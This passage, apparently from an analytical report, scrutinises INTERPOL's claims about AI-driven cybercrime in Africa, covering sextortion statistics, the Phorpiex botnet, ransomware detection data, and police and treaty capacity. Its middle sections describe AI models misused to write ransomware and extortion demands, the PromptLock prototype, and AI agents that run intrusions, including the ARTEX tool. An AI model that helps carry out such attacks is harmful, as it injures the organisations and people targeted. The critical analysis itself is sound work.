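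Governments can reduce this risk by letting phone companies check a name, number and face against a central database that returns only a yes or no, so the companies don't need to keep their own copies. The database remains a target, and a victim cannot replace a stolen face as easily as a password. A good liveness test limits the damage because a stolen photograph alone will not pass it. The test becomes less effective as deepfakes improve, and it does not stop officials from selling access to the records.

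## Sextortion and the 600,000 detections

An offender who threatens to release intimate images may have a real image, an AI-made fake or no image at all. AI matters most when the image is a fake, but INTERPOL's headline sextortion figure, 600,000 detections in Africa in 2025, mainly counts e-mails about images that do not exist.

### Real images, fakes and bluffs

Offenders usually obtain real images by deceit. *Surge in Online Blackmail/Sextortion Cases* (2025), a warning from Ghana's Cyber Security Authority, describes the usual method. The offender poses on social media as someone looking for love, as in romance fraud, and gains the victim's trust. The offender then secretly records an explicit video call with the victim or asks for private photographs, and afterwards demands payment, usually by mobile money. AI can supply the profile picture or write the messages, but the method works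 without it.

An offender can fake an intimate image from an ordinary social media photograph instead of tricking the victim into sending a real one, so the victim may never have sent anything to anyone. WeProtect Global Alliance's *A web of deceit* (2024) warned that generative AI lets offenders create credible images without first obtaining intimate ones.

A bluff requires even less, because the offender just sends the same threat to huge numbers of strangers and hopes that a few will believe it. The definition of sextortion in NCJTC's *The Urgent State of Sextortion* (2026), an American training leaflet on crimes against children, covers real, stolen and AI-generated images but not images the offender only claims to have. By that definition, most of INTERPOL's 600,000 detections would not be sextortion.

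INTERPOL does not separate these forms. It writes that sextortion "does not primarily seek financial gain" but psychological control, and two sentences later that most of the detected campaigns were mass e-mails demanding cryptocurrency. Recipients can safely ignore a bluff, but if an image exists, real or fake, they may need to have it taken down.

### How a Phorpiex campaign works

Most of the e-mails came through the Phorpiex botnet, a network of hijacked computers whose owners usually notice nothing. Check Point Research's *In the Footsteps of a Sextortion Campaign*, an early investigation by a security company, put the network at more than 500,000 infected computers, many thousands of which were sending sextortion e-mails.

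A hijacked computer downloads a list of e-mail addresses from a server the criminals control. A program then picks addresses at random, writes the threat and sends it. The Next Web (2019) reported that the program could send up to 30,000 messages an hour and that a single campaign could cover 27 million people. Each message contained one of the recipient's passwords from an old data leak. A recipient could easily take the password as proof that somebody had broken into their computer.

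All of this worked three years before the release of ChatGPT. Sophos' *Phorpiex Continues to Deliver Sextortion Spam*, the source INTERPOL cites on the botnet, states that the alleged videos do not exist and that very little about the attacks had changed by late 2024. Criminals may since have started using a chatbot to translate or vary the text, but that would be an incidental use of AI.

Few recipients pay. Sophos (2020) traced the money from millions of sextortion e-mails sent between September 2019 and February 2020, and found about 500,000 dollars in bitcoin. "Millions" means at least two million, so each message earned at most 25 cents on average. At that rate, 600,000 e-mails would bring in no more than 150,000 dollars, and less if security software blocked many of them. The scheme is still profitable because sending another message from somebody else's computer costs the criminals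 almost nothing.

### What the 600,000 counts

TrendAI presumably counted one detection each time its software recognised such an e-mail. At the speed reported in 2019, the program could send 600,000 messages in 20 hours. One person may receive dozens of them, and a spam filter may delete them all before anyone reads them. Police cases are far rarer, with the Ghanaian authorities recording 507 cases of online blackmail in the first nine months of 2025, according to Adom Online's *Ghana loses over GH¢19 million to cybercrime in 2025, CSA warns* (2025).

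The detections may not concern people in Africa. INTERPOL writes that they originated mostly in South Africa (30 per cent), Kenya (13), Côte d'Ivoire (11), Ethiopia (8) and Angola (4). Elsewhere it ranks Côte d'Ivoire third among "sextortion IP senders", with 64,111 detections, which is 11 per cent of 600,000. An IP address identifies a connection to the internet, so the shares appear to show where the sending computers were. Those computers send e-mails to people all over the world. A criminal in Europe could use a hijacked computer in Abidjan to threaten people in Canada, and TrendAI would count every e-mail it recognised as a detection from Côte d'Ivoire.

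INTERPOL also writes that Mali had the most sextortion detections in West Africa, with 3,494, but Côte d'Ivoire, which is also in West Africa, had 18 times as many. Both figures could be right if Mali's counts e-mails received and Côte d'Ivoire's counts e-mails sent, but INTERPOL does not explain the difference. If so, none of the 16 West African countries received more than Mali, and together they received fewer than 56,000 of the e-mails that TrendAI detected.

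A Phorpiex e-mail is not a sign of a deepfake either, because no image exists. INTERPOL's report comes closest to connecting TrendAI's data with deepfakes in a remark about sextortion "with potential deepfake usage" from South Africa. In its press release, INTERPOL dropped "potential" and wrote that sextortion and online harassment were "often facilitated by AI-generated deepfakes". It gave the 600,000 detections in the same sentence, without mentioning Phorpiex.

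The technology news site The Decoder then reported "about 600,000 cases of digital extortion involving deepfakes" in its article *Interpol says AI has become the "core operational driver of cybercrime"*. The article described detections as cases and implied that all of them involved deepfakes, where INTERPOL had said "often". The mistake was easy to make because the press release gave no indication that most of the 600,000 were bluff e-mails.

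### South Africa's 92 per cent

Another difficulty with detections is that South Africa's share of ransomware in Africa differs widely from one data set to another. INTERPOL reports that the country accounted for 92 per cent of TrendAI's ransomware detections in Africa and treats this as evidence that criminals target it most heavily.

| Company or organisation | What it detected | South Africa's share of Africa |
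|---|---|---|
| TrendAI | ransomware | 92% |
| Shadowserver Foundation | vulnerable systems | 44% |
| SOCRadar | phishing | almost 40% |
| TrendAI | sextortion e-mails, apparently by sender | 30% |
| FortiGuard Labs | botnet activity | 9% |

These are different threats, so the shares need not match. South Africa also has many large companies and data centres worth attacking. But a security company detects more threats where it protects more machines, and INTERPOL does not publish how many machines TrendAI protects in each country.

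To see why that number matters, suppose a company protects 92,000 computers in one country and finds ransomware 920 times, and protects 4,000 in another and finds it 80 times. The first country has 92 per cent of the detections, but a computer there is half as likely to be attacked.

The effect is clear in Cabo Verde, which had 16,997 ransomware detections, the second-highest number in Africa. Nigeria had 5,822, though it has more than 200 million inhabitants and Cabo Verde has about half a million. A single large customer, or one infected network that kept triggering the software, would explain this better than ransomware gangs taking a special interest in Cabo Verde.

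A detection also often records a failed attack, in which the software recognised the malicious file and stopped it. A hospital without such software could lose all its files without adding to TrendAI's count, so the places with the fewest detections can be the ones that suffered the most damage.

A company that watches the same customers from month to month can still use detections to spot a new campaign within hours, and the police or the internet provider can use an infected computer's address to warn its owner. To compare countries, INTERPOL would need the number of detections per protected machine.

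Child-protection figures can have the same problem. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American organisation, passes reports of suspected abuse to the police. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* lists 1.5 million reports connected to generative AI. More than 1.1 million of them came from Amazon, which had found possible abuse images in data for training AI systems. Those reports contained no usable information about offenders or victims. More than 182,000 other reports involved offenders who had possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse images. NCMEC published this breakdown next to the total, and INTERPOL should have done the same for the Phorpiex e-mails in its press release.

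### How often the images are fakes

Surveys and helplines show that extortion with fabricated images happens and is probably growing, though offenders still seem to use real images more often. Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for *Sexual Extortion and Young People* (2025). One in five of the teenagers had experienced sextortion. According to Thorn's *The state of sextortion in 2025*, 13 per cent of victims said the offender had used an AI-made fake, while 44 per cent said someone had recorded them or taken a screenshot without their consent.

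If one in five of all 1,200 respondents were victims, the 13 per cent would be about 31 people, so the true share could easily be several points higher or lower. The 13 per cent is still well above the 2 per cent of extortion complaints to the FBI that mention AI, but those complaints cover every kind of extortion and victims of all ages.

In Britain, children can ask the Report Remove helpline, which the charity Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) helps run, to get intimate images of themselves taken off the internet. It received 1,894 reports in 2025, and 21 per cent involved faked images, according to the IWF's *Analysis of Report Remove*. The IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) lists 397 reports involving faked images for all of 2025 and 420 for the first half of 2026.

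The IWF's analysts confirmed that the images were illegal, but the children were the ones who said they were fakes. The IWF still writes that its analysts "confirmed" the increase in AI-made or manipulated images. A child may call a real picture fake out of embarrassment, or fail to notice that a picture has been slightly altered. The category also includes images that offenders edited without AI.

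Many of these fakes may not involve extortion. Among the 1,175 reports from 2025 in which the IWF found illegal images, 394 showed signs of sextortion and 221 contained images that the child believed were faked. The IWF has not published how many reports fall into both groups, so the number of children facing extortion over a fake could be anywhere from zero to 221.

In February 2026, UNICEF announced a much larger figure from a study with INTERPOL and ECPAT, a network of child-protection groups. At least 1.2 million children in 11 countries disclosed that someone had turned their pictures into sexual deepfakes within the past year. In some countries this was one child in 25. The study counts children whose pictures were used this way for any purpose, and NCMEC reports that classmates often make such images with "nudify" apps. Extortion for money also occurs, and Canada's national tipline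 warned about it in October, according to *AI is being used to make sexualized deepfakes of teens* (Desai, 2026).

Law enforcement has begun to act against fabricated images, though not always because of extortion. In September 2026, Manhattan prosecutors seized 12 websites with deepfake videos of about 1,200 people (Bradbury, 2026, *12 celebrity deepfake websites seized by Manhattan DA*). INTERPOL's section on sextortion includes only one criminal case, the arrest of four suspects in Côte d'Ivoire over the extortion of an American teenager in 2022. Its account of that case does not mention AI.

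### Two claims about young people

INTERPOL's most specific claim about deepfakes and sextortion in Africa is that losses among "teen victims (18–24)" in Ghana rose fivefold in 2025, largely because offenders fabricated images from social media photographs. Its source is Graphic Online's *Sextortion*, an opinion column by a cybercrime investigator, which supports little of this claim.

The losses did rise almost fivefold, from 103,663 to 499,044 cedis, but these figures cover only the first four months of each year. They come from the Cyber Security Authority and include victims of all ages. The column adds that many of the victims in 2024 were aged 18 to 24. It also says many criminals use deepfakes, but it attributes the rise in losses to better organised and more aggressive gangs. The authority blames "increasingly sophisticated methods" and describes secretly recorded video calls, without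 mentioning AI.

The sums are also small. At early 2025 exchange rates, the second figure is about 32,000 dollars, and the increase is roughly 25,000 dollars. There were 155 cases in the first period and about as many in the second, so the average loss rose from about 670 cedis to about 3,200. A few large payments could account for that rise. Offenders may also have started to demand more.

INTERPOL also claims that Meta removed 635,000 accounts in 2025 "for exploiting children", a tenfold increase from 2023, and presents this as part of a shift towards sextortion of minors. But the source it cites, Meta's *Expanding Teen Account Protections and Child Safety Features* (2025), reports that Meta had removed nearly 135,000 Instagram accounts for leaving sexualised comments on, or requesting sexual images from, accounts that adults run for children under 13. The other 500,000 were Facebook and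 Instagram accounts linked to those 135,000.

Asking for such images can be the start of sextortion, but Meta does not mention blackmail in connection with these removals or give a figure for Africa or for 2023. The tenfold increase may come from comparing the number with an earlier announcement. DW's *Meta removes Instagram accounts running sextortion scams* (2024) reported that Meta had taken down about 63,000 accounts in Nigeria, almost exactly a tenth of 635,000. Those accounts were involved in sextortion, but the removal took place in 2024 and covered one country, so dividing one number by the other does not measure growth.

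### The harm and why few victims report it

The best evidence of serious harm comes from financial sextortion of teenage boys, which mostly uses real images. NCMEC (2026) received more than 50,000 reports of it in 2025, up from more than 36,000 in 2024. A 2024 law requiring American companies to report the online enticement of children, which includes sextortion, probably explains part of the increase. NCMEC knows of at least three dozen boys in the United States who have taken their own lives after being victimized this way.

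Speed adds to the danger. Axios' *AI's darkest turn* (2025) reports that NCMEC noticed in late 2023 that offenders were moving much faster than in earlier cases, which had lasted days or even years. The IWF describes conversations in which the offender turns from friendly to threatening as soon as the boy has sent a picture. Offenders often show the victim a list of his own social media contacts, so he can see who would receive the picture. Boys made 98 per cent of the sextortion reports to the British helpline.

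A fake picture can do similar damage. People are poor at telling fakes from real pictures, so classmates or relatives who see it may believe it, and the victim has to convince them that it is false. A bluff e-mail can also frighten someone badly, but the sender has nothing to publish.

Victims stay silent mainly out of shame and fear. Those who sent a picture may expect their parents or the police to blame them, and offenders exploit this fear. In Thorn's *2025 youth perspectives on online safety* (2026), preteens were less likely than in past years to tell anyone or to seek help in person after a sexual experience online. Many young people asked an AI chatbot for advice instead. NCMEC and the Ghanaian authority both warn that the demands often continue after a victim pays.

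Most reports to NCMEC come from companies that notice the abuse on their own services, not from victims. Companies are becoming a less dependable source as offenders move conversations to encrypted apps, whose operators cannot read the messages.

African data are even scarcer. *A growing threat?*, Hoang's study of Ghana, Côte d'Ivoire and Cabo Verde, found few figures on online sexual exploitation of children because victims seldom report it and the channels for reporting are weak. MyJoyOnline (2025) gives 32 reported cases in the first half of 2025 for Ghana, a country of about 35 million people. The Graphic Online column compares Ghana's 1.4 sextortion cases per 100,000 people with about eight in the United States and concludes that Ghana's lower rate reflects under-reporting. That explanation is plausible, but the comparison cannot establish it because the American figure consists largely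 of reports from companies and includes victims abroad.

Some services let young victims act without telling anyone they know. NCMEC's Take It Down turns an image into a digital fingerprint, which participating companies use to find and remove copies. It received more than 130,000 requests in 2025 and is available in 36 languages. It can help with both real and fake images, but only on participating platforms.

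## Malicious software and automated attacks

INTERPOL writes that criminals now use AI to automate "every stage" of an attack, including reconnaissance, phishing, extortion and evasion. Its director of cybercrime, Neal Jetton, made the same claim in a statement quoted by OCCRP. The claim is hardest to support for break-ins to computer systems, which have many technical stages. INTERPOL's evidence from 2025 for these break-ins is little more than a laboratory prototype, a scanning tool and an unsourced remark about two ransomware gangs. Attacks in autumn 2026 support the claim much better, but hardly any of that evidence comes from Africa.

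### The stages of an attack

INTERPOL reprints a diagram by Fortinet that divides a ransomware attack into six stages. The attackers research a target, get into its network, install the ransomware, look for other machines to infect, encrypt the files (scramble them so nobody can read them without a key) and send a ransom note. Many gangs also copy the data before encrypting it, so they can threaten to publish it even if the victim has backups.

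INTERPOL's four examples leave out the middle of this sequence, when the attackers spread from one machine to the rest of the network, but "every stage" would have to include it.

The word "automate" is also vague because it can refer to very different kinds of software. A worm copies itself from computer to computer by following fixed rules that somebody wrote. Machine learning can estimate which systems are likely to have a weakness, and generative AI can write a message or a piece of code for a person to use. An AI agent tries something, reads the result and chooses the next step itself.

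Long before generative AI, criminals used software that follows fixed rules to automate much of their work, such as encrypting thousands of files. Viruses and worms, which both spread by ordinary automation, made up 64 per cent of the malicious software that TrendAI detected in Africa in 2025. INTERPOL's chart of the most common botnets includes Andromeda and Mirai, which criminals were using at least six years before the release of ChatGPT.

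INTERPOL also says AI enables malware that evades signature-based detection, which compares files with known malicious ones. But malware that changes its own code to avoid a match has existed for decades. INTERPOL reports "multi-mutating worms" in West Africa without connecting them to AI.

Unlike a fixed program, an AI agent can respond to obstacles its author did not foresee. Good evidence for INTERPOL's claim would therefore show AI adapting in this way during real attacks, not just software working quickly.

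### PromptLock

INTERPOL's main example of AI-powered malware is PromptLock. On page 24 of its report, INTERPOL describes PromptLock as an "emerging strain" of ransomware that uses generative AI to write, adapt and run its own malicious code, but on page 27 it writes that the strain "remains a concept created in academia". Both passages cite the same article by ESET, a Slovak security company.

On 27 August 2025, ESET (2025) announced the discovery of PromptLock, which it described as the first AI-powered ransomware. PromptLock contained written instructions for a language model, which produced the malicious scripts while the program was running, whereas ordinary ransomware contains finished code. Based on these instructions, the program automatically determined whether to steal data or encrypt it.

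Two days later, ESET learned that PromptLock was a research prototype, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. Md Raz, a doctoral candidate at New York University's engineering school, and his colleagues had built it under the name "Ransomware 3.0". iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that the team had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a website that checks files for malware, without clearly marking it as academic work. ESET found it there and thought criminals had made it, although it did not work outside the laboratory.

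The experiment did show that a language model can handle several stages of an attack. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware Is the Emerging Threat That Could Bring Down Your Organization* describes how the program used freely available models to examine a computer's files, choose which to target and write a ransom note tailored to the victim. The program generated new scripts each time, which makes such attacks harder to recognise. But a criminal would still have to get the program running on the victim's computer before it could do any of this.

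Page 27 is therefore right and page 24 is misleading, since "emerging strain" suggests that criminals are spreading PromptLock. INTERPOL had time to notice the problem, because ESET called PromptLock a proof of concept in its first announcement, and INTERPOL's footnotes to the article are dated December 2025, about three months after the university's role became public.

### Qilin and Akira

INTERPOL writes in its executive summary that "AI-driven ransomware variants, such as those associated with the Qilin and Akira groups", increasingly target health care, power companies and schools. The sentence has no footnote, and INTERPOL does not repeat the claim in its chapters on ransomware and AI. The withdrawn paper that attributed 80 per cent of ransomware attacks to AI had also labelled Akira a user of AI, based on a web page with a prediction in its title.

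The term "AI-driven variant" describes the malware itself, so supporting it would require examining the code and finding that it contains or contacts an AI model, as ESET did with PromptLock. INTERPOL cites no such analysis for either gang, so its description of their ransomware as AI-driven has no known support. Members of both gangs may well use chatbots to write or translate messages, as other criminals do, but that would not make their ransomware AI-driven.

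### The African incidents

INTERPOL's chapter on ransomware describes five attacks on African infrastructure.

| Target | Date | Reported damage | INTERPOL's account of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| South African Weather Service | January 2025 | corrupted weather data, disruption to aviation and shipping | suspected ransomware |
| Nigeria Customs Service | August 2025 | cargo clearance halted at major ports, $18 million in storage fees | unnamed ransomware |
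| Uganda Electricity Transmission Company | August 2025 | monitoring systems for the power grid compromised | suspected ransomware |
| Namibia's national telecom provider | December 2024 | nearly 500,000 records exposed | Hunters International, a ransomware group |
| Paratus Telecom, Namibia | not given | core network functions disrupted | reportedly Akira |

INTERPOL does not mention AI in its account of any of the five incidents. In its overview of Southern Africa, however, it lists several of them and then writes that the region's institutions "remain vulnerable to the speed and scale of AI-enabled attacks". A reader could easily conclude that those incidents were AI-enabled.

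Even the evidence for ransomware is uneven. The headlines that INTERPOL cites for the South African and Nigerian cases refer only to a cyberattack. For Uganda, it cites Ransomware.live, a website that tracks ransomware gangs' claimed victims. The entry's web address contains "qilin" in encoded form, so the Qilin gang presumably claimed this attack. That could explain why INTERPOL connects the gang with power companies, but not why it uses the words "AI-driven". A gang's claim is also weak evidence of what it did, because gangs benefit from seeming more dangerous than they are.

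INTERPOL gives three explanations for the breach at Namibia's national telecom provider. On page 14 it calls the breach "a direct consequence of unpatched vulnerabilities", or flaws in software that had not been updated. On page 15 it attributes the breach to an actor associated with Hunters International. On page 23 it blames an administrative web portal left open to the internet, and adds that the breach was not attributed to a sophisticated attack.

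The second and third explanations are compatible, because a ransomware group could have entered through an open portal. The first is harder to reconcile with the third, because updating software fixes a flaw in it, while closing a portal changes who can reach it. A company that wanted to learn from the breach would need to know whether the software or the access controls had failed. INTERPOL's footnote to the portal explanation doesn't settle this, because it leads to an article about the attack on Paratus, a different company.

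None of the three explanations requires AI, and the breach happened in December 2024, before the period INTERPOL says its report covers. The report contains similar slips elsewhere. It dates a breach of the Nigerian Bureau of Statistics' website to 2025 but cites a 2024 article. It also reports a ransom demand over the customer database of Seychelles' central bank, but the title of its source names Seychelles Commercial Bank.

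These intrusions are the most serious African cases in the report, and they provide no evidence that AI automated any stage. The attackers may still have used AI. A chatbot could have helped them write a ransom note or repair a faulty script without leaving any trace on the victim's computers. Many of the countries INTERPOL surveyed also lack the forensic tools to find traces where they do exist.

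### What AI companies disclosed in 2025

Better evidence for 2025 comes from AI companies, which can see what their customers ask for. Infosecurity Magazine describes a criminal who used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to develop, refine and distribute several kinds of ransomware with features to avoid detection and prevent recovery. Anthropic's August 2025 report also describes a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations. The criminal used it to help choose which data to take and to write the ransom demands.

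Later that year Anthropic disclosed that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used AI agents for espionage. According to *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent*, by the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, the agents mapped the targets' systems, exploited weaknesses, moved through the networks and analysed what they found. These are the middle stages of an attack, which INTERPOL's examples leave out. The company also writes that the AI "followed a script", so people had planned at least part of the operation.

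These cases show that AI had carried out or helped with nearly every stage of an attack somewhere in the world by the end of 2025. INTERPOL's claim is defensible if it means only that. But INTERPOL made the claim in a report on Africa, to argue that AI had become the "core operational driver" of cybercrime there. A few cases elsewhere cannot show that such attacks were common in Africa.

AI companies' disclosures are a poor guide to how common criminal misuse of AI is. A company can report only the misuse it detects among its own customers, so criminals who run a downloaded model on their own machines do not appear. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and they have an incentive to pick dramatic ones, which make the company look vigilant and its model look capable.

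The security company Darktrace found malware written by AI in attacks that exploited a software weakness called React2Shell. In the same wave of attacks, somebody exploited a vulnerable system less than 120 seconds after it went online. The malware is evidence of AI use, but the speed is not, because an ordinary scanner can find a new system within seconds. Darktrace acknowledges that the malware was not significant for its novelty, but argues that AI makes usable attack tools easier to produce.

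### The rise in autumn 2026

Much of the change in 2026 involved ARTEX, an AI tool designed for penetration testing, in which an organisation pays experts to attack its systems so it can fix the weaknesses they find. ThreatRoundup, summarising The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), reports that ARTEX came out in July 2026 as open-source software, which anyone can copy, and that criminals were misusing it within weeks. Ghandour's *ARTEX Didn’t Invent New Attacks. It Ended Our Grace Period* (2026) reports that ARTEX gained an administrator's powers in under three hours in some attacks.

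ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026) explains that ARTEX lets people with minimal computer skills automate hacking. This is an important difference from 2025, when AI coding tools gave beginners on cybercrime forums little help. Beginners no longer have to turn a chatbot's answers into a working attack, because someone else has already built the tool.

ARTEX kept spreading after its removal from the software site GitHub on 8 October. The Hacker News reported that 8,427 ARTEX control pages were visible on the internet between June and late November, and 7,596 of them first appeared after the removal. Some of the pages belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, so the total does not show how many attackers used ARTEX.

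Statements by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) help date the rise in attacks. On 22 September, Martin wrote that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks (*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). On 3 November, Martin reported that officials still expected the rise (*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

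The early November statement may have been about attacks of all kinds, in which case AI-assisted attacks could already have been rising without much effect on the total. The NCSC may also have taken some weeks to recognise the pattern. Either way, the rise began at least eight months after the end of the year that INTERPOL's report covers.

The NCSC says the AI agents work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly, learn at once from their failures and cost little to run. They exploit no new weaknesses, and the NCSC believes that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. In an earlier assessment looking ahead to 2027, the NCSC expected the most significant development to come from AI-assisted research into new vulnerabilities. But the attacks it reported in November 2026 mostly increased the cost to victims of familiar security mistakes.

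TechCentral's *This is what an AI-run hacking spree looks like* (2026) describes how AI agents broke into the websites of more than 100 companies, including the American manufacturers Deere and SharkNinja. The attacks cost about 5,000 dollars in AI usage fees, or less than 50 dollars per company. At that price, a criminal can afford to attack firms that would not have been worth a skilled person's time.

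On 5 December the FBI (2026), in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government*, warned of campaigns against organisations worldwide since at least October. ("Super intelligence" is the American government's current term for AI.) The attackers used agents for "multiple phases of cyber intrusions, from reconnaissance through data exfiltration" (data theft). Among the signs of an agent, the FBI lists rapid changes to failed requests and the use of newly found passwords, the kind of choices that distinguish an agent from a fixed program.

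The FBI's claim is close to INTERPOL's but narrower. It refers to multiple phases rather than every phase, and its list ends with data theft and omits extortion. According to The Hacker News, people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

Neither the FBI nor CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, has published a count of attacks involving automated AI tools, so the size of the rise is unknown. Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI named no victims or culprits and announced no arrests. CISA said only that it had responded to "numerous" such attacks.

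The attacks that investigators recognise as involving AI may also be unrepresentative. The NCSC describes the current tools as noisy and therefore easy to detect, and ARTEX often leaves its own name in the victim's records. AI is easier to identify in these attacks than in one where a skilled criminal quietly used a chatbot. Part of the increase could therefore be due to the new tools being easier to detect. That seems unlikely to explain all of it, because American and British agencies both report responding to, or receiving reports of, real incidents.

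Tests of AI models make the rise more believable. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models solved the hardest hacking exercise built by Britain's AI Security Institute, a simulated network with no deliberately planted flaws. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability". Criminals may not have access to those two models, but the NCSC says cheap open models and illegally resold access are enough for the attacks it is seeing.

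The NCSC warned in November that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (*Cyber chief*, 2026). The FBI reports that such campaigns have already reached several infrastructure sectors. Both statements can be true, since breaking into a power company's customer portal is much easier than cutting off its electricity.

### Evidence from Africa

In the clearest African case, attackers used AI agents to breach a North African government's technology authority and exposed more than 300,000 national identity records, according to *ISS* (Whitehead, 2026), an article published on iAfrica.com on 15 October. If the report is accurate, AI did much more here than correct a message. But the article does not name the authority, which makes the case hard to check. INTERPOL's survey very probably excluded North Africa, so even an identical breach in 2025 would not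 have contributed to the 55 per cent.

One case cannot show how often such attacks happen, but there are good reasons to expect more. In 2025, the Shadowserver Foundation identified more than 6,000 exploitable vulnerabilities across Africa. INTERPOL describes them as well documented and easy to exploit. The most common targets included outdated routers and badly configured document systems. The NCSC says AI agents now find familiar weaknesses of this sort in minutes. Ghandour, writing for a digital-rights group whose region includes North Africa, likewise argues that the best defence against ARTEX is to fix old mistakes.

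The small number of public African cases is also weak evidence that attacks are rare, because INTERPOL found that many countries have no formal system for reporting incidents. An African ministry could have suffered an ARTEX attack in October without announcing it or even knowing which tool the attackers used.

There is strong evidence that, as of late 2026, AI agents automate most technical stages of some attacks, and moderate evidence that such attacks are becoming common in Britain and the United States. The claim is now plausible for Africa, where it rests on one reported case. This evidence does not support INTERPOL's account of 2025, because ARTEX did not come out until July 2026.

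## What police and laws can do

Most African police forces lack the equipment to investigate an ordinary online fraud, let alone one that uses AI. In INTERPOL's survey, 94 per cent reported too few digital forensics tools, which officers use to copy and search phones and computers, and 78 per cent reported shortages of money, vehicles, tracking devices and specialists. Apparently only eight of the 36 countries (22 per cent) have forensic units with a working knowledge of AI-driven threats, and only three (8 per cent) have analysts with advanced AI expertise.

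The lack of tools also limits what police can learn about how offenders use AI. A unit that cannot unlock an offender's phone will not find the chat histories on it, even if its officers know a lot about deepfakes.

The reported shortage of equipment is believable in countries where the whole cybercrime unit has fewer than ten people, even though police forces have little reason to tell INTERPOL that they have enough, because its Africa desk arranges training and sometimes supplies tools. About a third of countries already use AI to detect threats or analyse evidence. Lack of expertise was the main obstacle to adopting such tools in 33 of the 36 countries (92 per cent), including at least nine of the 12 that use AI to detect threats.

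In INTERPOL's report, 89 per cent of respondents named cross-border cooperation as the most significant barrier to successful investigations. Yet the same report says only half of the countries had significant difficulties with cases that span several jurisdictions. INTERPOL does not explain the gap, and the two questions may have differed. Within countries, 72 per cent complained of slow data exchange between agencies.

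### One request for evidence held abroad

Suppose a fraudster contacts a woman in Lusaka through Facebook, persuades her to invest and receives her money on a mobile phone number. An investigator wants to know who registered the number, where the money went and which internet connections the Facebook account used. The first two answers are in Zambia, but Meta, an American company, has the third.

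| Stage | What happens | What can cause delay |
|---|---|---|
| Records at home | The investigator asks the phone company and the bank | Companies often insist on a court order |
| Outgoing request | A prosecutor writes a formal request, and the justice ministry sends it abroad | Missing details, or no clear contact in the other country |
| Foreign review | Officials there check the request against their own law | The two countries define the crime differently |
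| Company search | A foreign court orders the company to hand over the records | The company may have deleted them |
| Return | The records go back through both governments | They may point to a third country, which needs a new request |

This procedure is called mutual legal assistance. Companies can give foreign police some basic account details without it, but they usually need an order from a court in their own country before they release private messages. An investigator would follow the same procedure to get a suspect's conversations with an American AI company's chatbot.

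INTERPOL gives durations only for the domestic stage. Phone companies often refuse to release SIM swap records without a court order, which can take weeks, and banks may wait weeks or months for permission to freeze an account. For a foreign request, if the prosecutor, the two ministries and the foreign court each took three weeks, the investigator would wait 12 weeks for a search that might take the company an hour.

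Fundi Skweyiya-Gushu, in allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026), points out that a single fraudulent payment may involve a mobile money provider, a bank, a phone company and a cryptocurrency exchange, each with part of the evidence. An investigator who approaches them one after another loses time at every step, while the fraudster can withdraw the money on the first day.

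Two quicker measures can protect the evidence and the money while the formal request is under way. Under a preservation request, a company keeps specified records but does not hand them over yet. A temporary freeze stops a payment but leaves open who owns the money. Both intrude less than a search, so a country can reasonably allow them at short notice and have a judge review them afterwards. Such a freeze saved the Senegalese petroleum company's 7.9 million dollars in 2025.

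Police can also exchange information through INTERPOL's secure network, I-24/7, which is much faster than going through ministries. This helps them find a suspect, but a court may not accept the information as evidence unless the police also obtain it formally. INTERPOL admits that its channels are often overwhelmed and cannot bypass national law.

### What the three conventions add

The Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, is the most widely accepted binding treaty on cybercrime, according to Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime*. Its members criminalise the same basic acts, give their police powers to preserve and collect electronic evidence, and maintain a 24-hour contact point for urgent requests. Members can also share useful information without waiting for a request. The Council of Europe's *Original instrument confirming Nigeria's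 accession to the Convention on Cybercrime received* stresses that membership creates personal contacts among hundreds of practitioners, who can then help each other in emergencies.

Thirteen African countries belong to the Convention on Cybercrime. Seven joined between December 2023 and June 2025, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026), which also lists open invitations to Kenya, Malawi, Mozambique and Seychelles. Invitations to Burkina Faso and Niger lapsed in December 2024 and April 2025, as the Council of Europe (2025) noted. INTERPOL says African members are inconsistent in using the convention's contact points and its rule on volunteering information.

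The convention's newer Second Protocol would let investigators ask a foreign company directly for an account holder's identity, removing several stages from the Lusaka example. It needs five ratifications to take effect and had four in June 2026, none from African countries. Cabo Verde, Ghana, Mauritius, Morocco and Sierra Leone had signed but not ratified it.

The African Union's Malabo Convention is wider in scope. It covers cybercrime, electronic transactions and personal data, and obliges members to set up data protection authorities (Digital Watch, *African Union adopts Malabo Convention*). *Stakeholders urge ratification of Malabo Convention for effective digital governance in Kenya* (Naliaka, 2026) dates its adoption to June 2014, but it came into force only in June 2023. Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) attributes the slow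 progress to the treaty's structure. African countries have generally passed separate laws on cybersecurity and data protection, so a government satisfied with one part of the treaty may still hesitate over another.

Chatham House counted 16 ratifications of the Malabo Convention in October 2025, while the Youth Democracy Cohort, a campaign group, gives 20 for 2026. Both can be right only if four more countries ratified it within about a year, which would be fast for a treaty that took nine years to come into force. Some governments have preferred the Budapest Convention. Benin and Cameroon had joined it by July 2024, when a list from the African Union (2024) showed that they had signed the Malabo Convention but not ratified it.

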